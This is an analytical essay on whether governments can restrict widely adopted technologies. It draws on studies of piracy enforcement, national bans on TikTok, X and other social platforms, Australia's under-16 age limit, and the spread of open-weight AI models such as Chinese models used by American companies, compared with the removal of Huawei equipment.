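Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* (2012) disputed the link between the law and sales. The researchers' best defence is that sales rose by 30% for heavily pirated rap and hip-hop, but by only 7% for genres such as classical and jazz. But they had only five comparison countries, and by their own test the estimate for rap and hip-hop could easily have arisen by chance. About 80% of French music sales were still physical in 2011, so even a real increase on iTunes affected a small part of the market. The record industry's international federation also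 paid Danaher to present the results, though the team says it worked independently.

Quintais and Poort write that the French effect diminished after 2009. The gap in sales between France and the other countries did seem to narrow towards the end, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The French effect may therefore have lasted two years, compared with six months in Sweden.

### Closing one site or blocking many

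Governments and courts increasingly turned from users to the sites that supplied them. In June 2011 German police seized kino.to, a website that linked to pirated films and series stored elsewhere and had received 79% of German visits to such sites. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed 5,000 internet users in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain throughout 2011.

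Germans reduced their visits to pirate sites by only 4.5% relative to users in the other countries. Former kino.to users reduced theirs by about 27%, but the drop would have been roughly 80% if none of them had switched to rival sites. Users of a banned social app may likewise move to another one. The researchers found little sign that Germans bought more DVDs, went to the cinema more often or used more legal online services.

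The seizure of kino.to also made the next seizure harder because it split the market. Over the following six months, an old rival and a new site each took about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. News coverage also drew some new people to piracy. Germans who had never used kino.to but read about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%, mainly when the articles named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk.

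American authorities had more success when they closed Megaupload in January 2012. That site stored the pirated files itself, so its closure also broke the links on many other sites. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by Danaher and Smith, compared countries where many people had used Megaupload with countries where few had, and estimated that the closure raised three film studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5%. An earlier version of the paper covered 12 countries for 18 weeks after the closure, according to the trade publication ICv2. Eighteen weeks is too short to show whether the gain lasted.

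Britain provides the best test of whether acting against several sites at once helps. Courts there ordered six internet providers, which together had 98% of the market, to block pirate sites in three waves. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. The 2014 data came from 24,620 internet users.

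| | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up on BitTorrent sites | Down on file-storage sites, no fall on BitTorrent sites | Down |
| Visits to services that disguise a user's location | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Affected users' visits to paid legal services | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

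The researchers think the number of sites mattered because finding new ones takes effort. When one site disappears, most of its users already know another, but when 19 disappear, more of them have to search for a site they trust, and some pay for Netflix instead.

The gains were small, however. The 7–12% increase meant the average affected person watched something on a legal service one extra time every four to six months. The researchers also observed only the three months after each wave, so they could not rule out that users later found other pirate sites.

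The later blocks may also have done more because the legal alternative had become more appealing as the number of blocked sites grew. Netflix reached Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and had many more customers by 2014. Germany had no comparable flat-rate film service when police closed kino.to.

A later case in Brazil suggests that this matters. Police closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most popular pirate streaming site, in November 2015, when Netflix already dominated the Brazilian subscription market. Like kino.to, the site only provided links. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) found that MegafilmesHD's users increased their visits to similar pirate sites by 20% and to Netflix by 6%. Students and the unemployed were the least likely to turn to Netflix, presumably because they could not afford it. Closing a single site can therefore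 move some people to a legal service, if one exists and they can pay for it.

### How much legal services achieved

Apple began selling individual songs through iTunes in 2003. Spotify, which lets people stream a large catalogue of music for a monthly fee or free with advertising, followed in 2008. Both gave people much of what they had wanted from Napster. Three pieces of evidence help to separate the effect of such services from that of enforcement:

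- **Television in the United States.** The broadcaster NBC removed its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, and piracy of them rose by 11.4%. When NBC returned nine months later, piracy did not fall significantly. Some viewers had apparently learned to pirate and saw no reason to stop.
- **Music and film in the Netherlands.** Between 2008 and 2012 music piracy declined while piracy of films and television almost doubled. Spotify had arrived, but there was no equally good service for video. A general fear of prosecution would have reduced both.
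- **Reasons given by Swedes.** In a 2010 survey, 52% of respondents said they used file-sharing sites less for music than a year earlier. Among those who had cut back, 56% gave Spotify as a reason and 34% the new law. (They could give more than one.)

Quintais and Poort, who report all three, conclude that affordable legal services caused the decline in piracy and that enforcement contributed little. They also surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries and found that national piracy rates varied more with income than with the strictness of the law. Spain, for example, has many enforcement measures and a lot of piracy. But countries with more piracy have more reason to adopt such measures, so this comparison can't show that the measures fail.

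Research on both sides has funders with a stake in the findings. Google paid for Quintais and Poort's research, and the American film industry's trade association gives money to the university centre that produced the British and Brazilian studies. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds.

Revenue is harder to interpret than piracy. Global sales of recorded music fell from $25.2 billion in 1999 to $14.6 billion in 2014, according to Quintais and Poort. Danaher and colleagues note that estimates of how much of the decline was due to file sharing range from a fifth to all of it. iTunes itself probably caused some of the rest, since customers could buy one song instead of a whole album. Revenue kept falling for 11 years after the store opened, so a legal substitute alone was not enough to stop the decline.

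Revenue began growing again in 2015 as streaming spread. It reached $17.3 billion in 2017 and about $29.6 billion in 2024, which is still well below its 1999 level after inflation. Streaming is the obvious explanation, but courts were also blocking more sites in those years. No study has tested how well Spotify or Netflix would have done if piracy had carried no legal risk.

### Fewer pirates, but not always less piracy

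Quintais and Poort's surveys show how many internet users had pirated music, films, series, books or games in the previous year:

| Country | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 69% | 52% |
| Spain | 71% | 64% |
| Sweden | 47% | 38% |
| France | 45% | 40% |
| Britain | 38% | 36% |
| Germany | 28% | 29% |

The number of people pirating fell almost everywhere, but in most of these countries those who still did it pirated more on average, for most types of content. Almost all of them also paid for some content, and they typically consumed about twice as much legally as people who did not pirate.

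MUSO, a company that tracks piracy for the entertainment industry, counted about 216 billion visits to pirate sites in 2024, 6% fewer than in 2023. Only about 14 billion were for music, while visits for books and comics increased. Piracy has become a smaller problem where legal services are good and cheap, but more than two decades of enforcement have not ended it anywhere.

Closing one service therefore moved most of its users to other suppliers, though usually not all of them. The lasting fall in the number of pirates came as legal services spread. Repeated blocking probably helped, but the evidence covers only months.

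The record companies might have done better to keep Napster open under their control. In February 2001 Napster offered them $1 billion over five years for licences, and they refused. Some users would have left for Gnutella once Napster charged them, but Napster could have kept filtering and billing the rest. A government that wants to close a hosted chatbot faces a similar choice if the chatbot's users can switch to an open-weight model that does much the same.

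## Will governments take a popular app away? TikTok and other social apps

Napster lost in court because its users were copying music illegally, but TikTok's users were breaking no law when the American government tried to take the short-video app away. The government objected to the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, and spent more than five years trying to force a sale or a shutdown. India banned TikTok overnight in 2020, when about 200 million Indians used it. If adoption alone prevented restriction, India should have had at least as much trouble banning the app as the United States did.

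### The American attempt

American officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain TikTok users' data through ByteDance or influence what Americans watched. In August 2020, when the app had about 100 million American users, President Donald Trump issued two orders. One banned transactions with ByteDance, which would have removed TikTok from app stores and later cut off its hosting. The other required ByteDance to sell its American business.

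Two federal judges blocked the ban that autumn, largely because the emergency law Trump relied on does not let a president restrict the exchange of informational material such as films and photographs. Three TikTok creators brought one of the cases, but an app with far fewer users could have won on the same legal ground. Joe Biden revoked the ban in 2021. In December 2022 Congress barred TikTok from federal government devices, a narrower measure that met almost no resistance.

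Congress then gave the government a firmer legal basis for restricting TikTok. A law that Biden signed in April 2024 gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the app. If it did not, app stores could no longer offer or update TikTok, and hosting companies could no longer serve it. Using the app would remain legal, but companies that broke the law faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, so one that kept serving 170 million people risked a fine of up to $850 billion.

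TikTok had tried to stop the bill by mobilising its users, as Uber had done in New York. In March 2024 it showed them a screen urging them to call their representatives, and the calls swamped congressional offices. The committee handling the bill approved it 50–0 the same day, and some members took the campaign as proof of the influence they feared. The House later passed the law 360–58 and the Senate 79–18.

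The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans* (Turvy and Scharlach, 2026) points out that the justices relied only on the danger to users' data and did not endorse the argument about covert manipulation.

By then neither the outgoing nor the incoming president wanted to enforce it. Biden's administration signalled that it would leave enforcement to Trump, who had promised to save the app. Fortune's *TikTok says it will ‘go dark’* (2025) reports that TikTok complained that these statements did not reassure the companies it depended on, and demanded a definite promise. It got none and went offline on the evening of 18 January. Service resumed about 14 hours later, after Trump said he would delay enforcement. Apple and Google waited until mid-February to put TikTok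 back in their app stores.

Some users had already moved to RedNote, another Chinese app, which stores its data in China and follows Chinese censorship rules. RedNote's American audience peaked at about 3.4 million people a day, or 2% of the number who used TikTok, and had fallen to about 800,000 by March. Turvy and Scharlach overstate what happened when they conclude that the ban produced the outcome it was supposed to prevent. The blackout lasted 14 hours, which is too short to show where the other 98% of TikTok's users would have gone after a month.

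The law allowed one 90-day extension if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump never certified this, and instead issued a series of orders telling the Justice Department not to enforce the law. TikTok operated for a year in violation of the law, which the Supreme Court had upheld, and Congress did nothing about it.

### Did the users save TikTok?

The obvious explanation is that politicians were afraid of TikTok's 170 million users. Trump himself had 14.7 million followers on the app, and Dawn's *TikTok establishes joint venture to end US ban threat* (2026) reports that he credited it with his appeal to young voters.

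Public support for a TikTok ban fell between 2023 and 2025. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (2025) reports that 50% of American adults supported a ban in March 2023, 32% in summer 2024 and 34% in early 2025. NewsNation's *Support for TikTok ban declining among US adults* reports that Pew found 38% support in autumn 2023. In the early 2025 survey, 45% of non-users supported a ban, compared with 12% of TikTok users.

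The growth of TikTok's audience cannot explain the 16-point fall in support for a ban since March 2023. Non-users were 33 percentage points more likely than users to support a ban, so about half of all American adults (16/33) would have had to take up TikTok within two years for new users alone to have caused the fall. Only a little over a third used it at all (Sherman, 2026, *TikTok deal for U.S. venture delivers on Trump promise*). Support also fell among people who still didn't use the app.

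Trump came out against a ban in 2024, after support for one had already fallen by 12 of the 16 points, so he did not cause most of the decline. Support may have been unusually high in the March 2023 survey, which coincided with a congressional hearing on TikTok and came a few weeks after a Chinese balloon had crossed the country. The share of people who regarded the app as a threat to national security also fell, from 59% to 49% in the two years to early 2025.

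Pew found that 74% of people who opposed a TikTok ban gave free speech as a major reason, and users and non-users were equally likely to do so. Only 48% cited people who rely on TikTok for income. Trump changed his mind partly because of TikTok's users, but he also had other reasons. ByteDance's investors included the trading firm Susquehanna, whose co-founder Jeff Yass is a major Republican donor, and a sale gave Trump something to bargain over with China.

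### What the joint venture changed

The dispute ended on 22 January 2026, when a new company took over parts of TikTok's American business.

| | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each, ByteDance 19.9%, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors about 30% |
| American users' data | On Oracle's servers, with outside audits |
| Rules on content | The new company decides |
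| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the new company, which retrains it on American data |
| Advertising and online sales | Still with TikTok's global business |
| The app itself | Users keep it |

According to Silver Lake's announcement of the venture, the new company will also review the source code with Oracle's help. This may catch a hidden route for sending data to China. But Oracle was already hosting American data before the law, and Fortune (2026) writes that the whole arrangement looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

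The algorithm is the weakest part of the deal. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) explains that the law effectively required a "qualified divestiture". Under the statute, such a divestiture rules out any continuing cooperation with ByteDance on operating the recommendation algorithm. Licensing the algorithm from ByteDance is hard to reconcile with this, and members of both parties have questioned the deal. But the president decides whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided that this one did.

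TikTok says it now serves more than 200 million Americans. Congress had threatened a total ban to force a change of owner, and the ownership changed only in part. The deal probably reduced any risk of data theft, but it did much less to reduce any risk that China could influence what Americans see, because ByteDance still supplies the software that chooses the videos.

On the night of 18 January, the law put enough pressure on a handful of companies that TikTok went offline throughout the country before any official had issued a fine. Turvy and Scharlach see the wider episode as a sign of how hard it has become for a state to govern a technology that society can't do without, but the shutdown suggests otherwise. In the terms used earlier, the failure was political rather than practical, because the president had a restriction that worked and chose not to use it.

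### India's overnight ban

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in the Himalayas, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later, the Indian government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. It used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets officials block online services for national security reasons through largely confidential proceedings. The order did not need a vote in Parliament or prior approval from a court.

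Google and Apple removed TikTok from their Indian stores, internet providers blocked it, and the company stopped serving Indian users within about a day. People who get around a network block can normally still use the service, but TikTok itself was turning Indian users away, which made the ban much harder to evade. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021, and ByteDance then laid off most of its Indian employees.

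After India banned TikTok, users could switch to similar apps. Instagram began offering Reels, its copy of TikTok, in India nine days after the ban, and YouTube chose India for the first trial of Shorts that September. Indian companies rushed out apps such as Moj and Josh, which quickly gained tens of millions of users. In the long run, Instagram and YouTube gained the most, so the ban mainly replaced a Chinese company with two American ones.

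Viewers lost little from the ban, but many creators lost a lot. TikTok's algorithm showed people videos from strangers when it predicted they would like them, so a farm worker or a housewife in a small town could reach millions without knowing anyone influential. Instagram's users were more urban and better off, and creators could not transfer their followers there. Some rebuilt their audience, while others lost an income that had exceeded their wages. The government paid no compensation. Most of the 200 million users therefore depended little on TikTok, while a small minority depended on it heavily but were too scattered to resist much, as Olson would have predicted.

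The ban has lasted. When TikTok's website briefly became reachable from India in August 2025, the government said it had not lifted the block. India gave data security as its reason for the ban but published no evidence of misuse, and nobody outside the government can estimate how much harm the ban prevented. The timing suggests that India also wanted to punish China, which the ban clearly did.

### Nepal and Brazil

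Nepal's ban on social media platforms is the best-known case of a ban that went wrong. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms that had failed to register with it, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, WhatsApp and X. Four days later young people protested in Kathmandu and other cities, and police shot and killed at least 19 of them. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds set fire to the parliament building, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned.

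The ban helped start the protests, but it does not by itself explain the fall of the government. Before the ban, young Nepalis had been sharing videos that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with their own prospects, in a country where about a fifth of young people had no work. They were angry about corruption, and many saw the ban as an attempt to silence them. The largest and most destructive protests came after the platforms were back, when protesters were angry mainly about the killings. If the police had not opened fire, Oli might well have survived the humiliation of lifting the ban.

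Nepal had also banned TikTok alone in November 2023. That ban lasted nine months, until the company agreed to the government's conditions, and it didn't cause protests on the scale of those in 2025. People could still use Facebook and WhatsApp during that ban. In 2025 the government blocked nearly all the popular services at once, in a country where millions of families rely on them to talk to relatives working abroad. TikTok had registered by then and stayed online, so the protesters could use it to organise.

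In Brazil, a judge blocked X, formerly Twitter. Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court had ordered the company to suspend accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused and closed its Brazilian office. On 30 August 2024, Moraes suspended the service, which more than 20 million Brazilians used, until X obeyed his orders, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000, for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location.

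Internet providers blocked X within a day or so, and a panel of five judges unanimously confirmed the order. More than two million people, most of them Brazilians, joined the rival network Bluesky in the following days. X's owner, Elon Musk, called Moraes a dictator, but the company eventually met all the conditions, and the judge restored the service on 8 October.

Critics objected to Moraes having that power, and especially to the fines for ordinary users, but the suspension changed X's behaviour in less than six weeks. It helped that everyone knew Musk could get the service back by complying, which gave X's users a reason to be angry with the company as well as the court.

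### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The original law set a fine of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that failed to do so. Children and parents face no penalty.

The first figures sounded impressive. The country's online safety regulator announced in eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that companies had acted on a very large number of accounts. Many of these were probably duplicates or no longer in use, because surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect until about three months after:

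| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |

The number of children with an account fell by about 20%, and the number using the platforms fell by about 5%. The fall for Instagram could be due to chance. Children can watch many videos without logging in, which the law allows.

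An independent study reached a similar result. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents before and after the law took effect, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms afterwards. The researchers also compared daily use among adolescents just under 16 and just over, since the law affects only the younger group. They found no clear difference, but too few participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday for a useful comparison. The effect on the share of daily users could be anywhere from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83, a range too wide to show whether the law reduced daily use.

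Few of the children who kept an account had to do anything clever to keep it. Half told eSafety that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Over a third had an account that gave their age as 16 or more. Only 2–3% of the under-16s in Barnes and colleagues' study had used a VPN or a similar tool. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms let children repeat the same age test until they passed. The failure is mainly administrative, because the companies were not applying the rule. It is too early to say how many children would evade it if they did.

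To punish a company, the regulator must prove that the company did not take reasonable steps. Finding children on its platform is not enough, and the evidence takes time to gather, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. In June 2026 the government said it would double the maximum fine, The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026) reported. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the regulator was preparing to sue over five services but had not yet filed a case. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) describes November hearings on claims by a rights group and the online forum Reddit that the law itself violates the freedom of political communication.

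The age limit is politically secure so far. About two-thirds of parents supported it before it began, the same share supported it three months later, and the people it restricts are too young to vote.

### Users who wish the app did not exist

Supporters and opponents of bans tend to assume that an app's daily users want it to exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists tested this assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a study of more than 1,000 American university students.

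The economists first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59, which suggests that students value TikTok highly. The economists then asked students about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. On average, students would have paid $28 for this. They had reason to answer honestly, because the researchers had told them that their choices might be carried out.

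The two answers are consistent if students use TikTok partly because they would feel left out otherwise. Someone who quits alone misses what everyone else is talking about, but would miss much less if everyone quit. The researchers calculated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist.

That is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 12% of TikTok users support a ban. But the students were considering a four-week break among people at their university, with no government involved. Someone may be glad to see TikTok disappear and still object to the state removing it, particularly if their main concern is free speech. The students may also have been more willing to give up TikTok for a month than permanently. Even so, the experiment weakens the argument from dependence. In Arthur's model, each adopter makes a technology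 more valuable to the next. With TikTok, each new user may instead increase the disadvantage of staying away, and a ban that covers everyone would remove that disadvantage.

An Australian child who loses an account while most classmates ignore the ban and keep theirs is in the same position as a student who quits an app alone. There are small signs of improvement. The share of children who told eSafety that those without social media are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and the pressure on parents eased a little. If companies began applying the age limit properly, children could find it easier to comply because their friends would be leaving too.

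### What a sudden block teaches

On 29 September 2014, during large pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram without warning. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), by the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, tracks users who had attached their location to their posts.

When China blocked Instagram, roughly half of the users Hobbs and Roberts could observe in the mainland disappeared from the service almost at once. Most of the others got round the block, generally with a VPN, which also gave them access to everything else that China censors. Many of these new VPN users joined Twitter and Facebook, which the authorities had blocked for years. They read banned Wikipedia pages on politics and followed Chinese dissidents, although they had shown little interest in politics before. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that the block led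 millions of people to acquire VPNs.

The block removed about half of Instagram's users in China, and the app never regained a mass audience there. The other half became harder to censor than before, which the authorities could hardly have wanted. As with the police and encryption, how well the block worked depends on what the authorities wanted to keep from whom. If they wanted to stop pictures of the protests from reaching the general public, losing half of Instagram's users helped.

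Hobbs and Roberts attribute the effect to suddenness. People will look for a VPN when they lose a service they use every day overnight, but not to reach one they have never used. This is an argument for restricting a service before people get used to it, or for withdrawing it slowly. India's ban was just as sudden, though, and most users moved to another video app. People seem to evade a ban out of habit mainly when they have no lawful substitute. Instagram can supply short videos when another app is banned, but people who lose Instagram can't find their friends and photographs elsewhere.

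### Why some bans held

| Case | People affected | Lawful substitutes | Who could decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, India, 2020 | About 200 million | Good, within weeks | A ministry | Still blocked in 2025 |
| TikTok, United States, 2025 | 170 million | Good | Congress, then the president | President didn't enforce it; partial sale |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Over 20 million | Fair | A judge | Lasted until X complied |
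| 26 platforms, Nepal, 2025 | Much of the population | Few | The government | Withdrawn after four days |
| Under-16 accounts, Australia, 2025 | Most children over 10 | Several | Parliament, then a regulator | In force, but most children remain |
| Instagram, China, 2014 | Millions | Poor for contacts abroad | The government | Held, with heavy evasion |

The number of users predicts these outcomes poorly. The ban that affected the most people was one of the most successful, while Nepal gave up a ban that affected far fewer. The type of government doesn't fully explain the outcomes either. India and Brazil hold competitive elections, yet fewer people seem to have evaded their bans than China's.

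The number of institutions that had to agree explains more. One Indian ministry could act alone, and in Brazil one judge could act first and seek his colleagues' approval later. In the United States, Congress and the courts supported the law, but it still needed a president willing to enforce it. Britain's secret order to Apple and the European Union's long argument over scanning messages differed in much the same way. Powers that make it easy to restrict a product after mass adoption are also easy to abuse, so a country may reasonably prefer a slower procedure even though it will sometimes fail.

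The motive for a ban also mattered. India acted two weeks after soldiers had died, and Brazil's judge was enforcing specific orders that X had openly defied. The American case rested on what China might do in future. TikTok could point out that the government had shown no evidence of manipulation in the United States, and 61% of those who opposed a ban told Pew that a lack of evidence was a major reason for their opposition. A danger that has not yet occurred has to hold the public's attention for the years a law takes to get through Congress and the courts, and the danger from TikTok did not hold it that long.

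Substitutes explain the difference between India and Nepal, and between Nepal's two bans. They do not explain why the American ban failed, because Americans also had Reels and Shorts. Good substitutes make a ban tolerable, but someone in power still has to want it. The size of TikTok's audience probably made Trump less willing to ban it. He tried to ban the app when it had 100 million American users and rescued it when it had 170 million. This fits the view that adoption hinders restriction, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one politician who also had other reasons to change course.

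Australia had the political will and much of the public behind it, but its age limit was hard to enforce. A company can block an app for everyone by refusing all connections from a country, but to block it for children, it has to identify them, and it loses users when it does so correctly. An age limit can therefore be harder to enforce than a full ban, even though it is milder for the public. *How Social Media and Chatbot Bans Could Backfire* (Spichak, 2026) describes a Canadian bill that would set an age limit for AI chatbots. Governments that plan such limits will have to rely on companies that have the same incentive not to identify children.

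## Can released model weights be restricted?

TikTok went offline across the United States in one night because a handful of companies could cut it off. Nobody can cut off an open-weight model this way, because people run their own copies.

Copying alone would make a recall difficult, as it did with encryption software. Weights are even harder to track because people change them. They train a model further on their own data, compress it to fit cheaper hardware or merge it with another model, and often publish the result under a new name. Investigators can find exact copies of a file by searching for its digital fingerprint, but even a little further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. Other companies then build the altered model into products, and their customers may never learn where the model came from.

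### From Stable Diffusion to DeepSeek

The image generator Stable Diffusion shows how little a developer can do to withdraw model weights once they are public. Stability AI released its weights to the public in August 2022. In 2024 Runway, which had helped to develop it, deleted one of the most popular versions from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but other users put copies back on the site.

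In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody shared them through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove the copies. By mid-March, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had trained a version to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta let most companies use the next generation, Llama 2, for free.

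The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it. DeepSeek also published smaller models it made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Lawmakers writing a rule against DeepSeek's models therefore have to decide whether it covers an American model that DeepSeek retrained, and whether it also covers everything other people have made from that retrained model.

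Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the past year, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the ranking the report used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while another's test system downloads the same files every night.

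### Inside three American companies

That congressional report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes in more detail how firms use these models. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published it on 20 November 2026, after seven months of document requests and briefings. They examined three companies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, drew the chairmen's attention by saying that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

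Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. It built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a customer with a policy against Chinese AI could have unknowingly broken it by using Composer 2.

The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run, a small sum for a company of its size. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could switch most of its other uses almost at once.

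The companies had ordinary commercial reasons for using these models. In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accepted that the models can offer competitive abilities at lower cost and with more freedom to customise. A company that runs a model on its own servers also keeps its customers' data away from the developer, and the committees agreed that this greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. But running the model this way makes its use harder to trace. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so nobody could have found the models in the companies' purchase records.

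Besides their concerns about data, the chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. They also expect the models to become more expensive once companies depend on them, and point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. An old licence normally still covers copies obtained under it, so the new terms would mainly hurt companies that want the newest version.

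The report's 12 recommendations include government support for an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. The report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. A company with no federal contracts could still use Qwen if it did not run a power grid or water system. The chairmen think the danger is serious but do not expect to get the weights back.

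### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models with that of network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee's October 2012 report, *Investigative Report on the US National Security Issues* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012), advised American companies not to buy the equipment and said that government computer systems should not contain either firm's components (Pennington, 2012, *US panel*). According to the chairmen's report, carriers, especially small rural ones, kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked.

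Congress later created a programme, known as "rip and replace", that pays carriers to remove the equipment. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), from the agency that regulates American telecommunications, gives most of its history:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2012 | The House Intelligence Committee warned against the equipment |
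| 2020 | The law creating the programme took effect, and Congress provided $1.9 billion |
| December 2024 | Congress authorised another $3.08 billion, enough to cover the approved costs of $4.98 billion |
| December 2025 | Carriers had completed 13 of 126 projects |
| June 2026 | Carriers had completed 53 of 126 projects |

Fourteen years after the warning, carriers had finished 42% of the projects. The FCC's figures don't show what share of the equipment has been removed, since one project may involve far more equipment than another. By the end of May the agency had approved $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the expected cost, though carriers can submit claims after doing the work. One larger company, Level 3, has until May 2027.

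Technical difficulty explains only part of this delay. For almost eight years the government mostly warned carriers about the equipment and did not pay them to remove it. The first appropriation then covered only about 39.5% of the approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. After the FCC made the rest of the money available in spring 2025 and set a May 2026 deadline, the number of completed projects quadrupled in six months. The carriers that have not finished complain of late deliveries, labour shortages, bad weather and slow permits, and the FCC has given most of them more time.

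The programme's cost is roughly $15 per American. An auction of radio frequencies has since repaid the $3.08 billion the FCC borrowed, but the public still bore the cost, because the government could have spent the proceeds on something else. If Congress had stopped the purchases in 2012, carriers would have paid more for equipment at the time, but far less of it would have needed replacing.

The case supports the chairmen's view that late removal is slow and expensive, but it does not show that adoption makes removal impossible, since carriers are removing the equipment. It also does not fit the Collingridge dilemma well, because Congress was warned early and left the decision to carriers. The government has been less strict with the chairmen's other example, the Chinese drone maker DJI. In December 2025 it restricted new foreign-made models but let people keep flying the drones they had.

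### A model and a radio mast

To replace a radio, a carrier must order another one, perhaps wait for a permit to work on federal land, and send a crew up the mast. It must then destroy the old radio and prove that it did. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a Utah provider could not prove this and paid $11,000 to settle the FCC's investigation.

Engineers can replace a model from the office, whatever the weather, though the new one may need further training on the company's data and the company has to test its software again. DoorDash's longest estimate for a replacement was six months. It had an interest in looking independent of China, but companies have also switched quickly in the other direction. CFi.CN's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026) reports that the start-up Lindy replaced Anthropic's models entirely with DeepSeek's, and that most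 companies mix several models and choose among them by task. For companies like these, the chairmen's comparison overstates how long a replacement would take. However, a company that gave up an inexpensive Chinese model might have to pay more every month for an American one, and the extra payments could eventually exceed the cost of switching.

The chairmen make a stronger argument when they say that a model is harder to find than a mast. A mast stays where the carrier built it, and the carrier knows what is on it, but Anysphere's customers did not know what was inside Composer 2. An inventory of models would be fairly easy to start now, while the companies that adapted them still remember what they used, and much harder to reconstruct after several more rounds of training and renaming. This is a good reason to keep records early, whether or not a ban follows.

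Rip and replace also relies on owners whom the government can identify and locate, and who cooperate because it pays them. Airbnb and DoorDash fit that description well enough. Someone who keeps a model to break into banks will not certify that they have deleted it, and inspectors would not know where to look for it.

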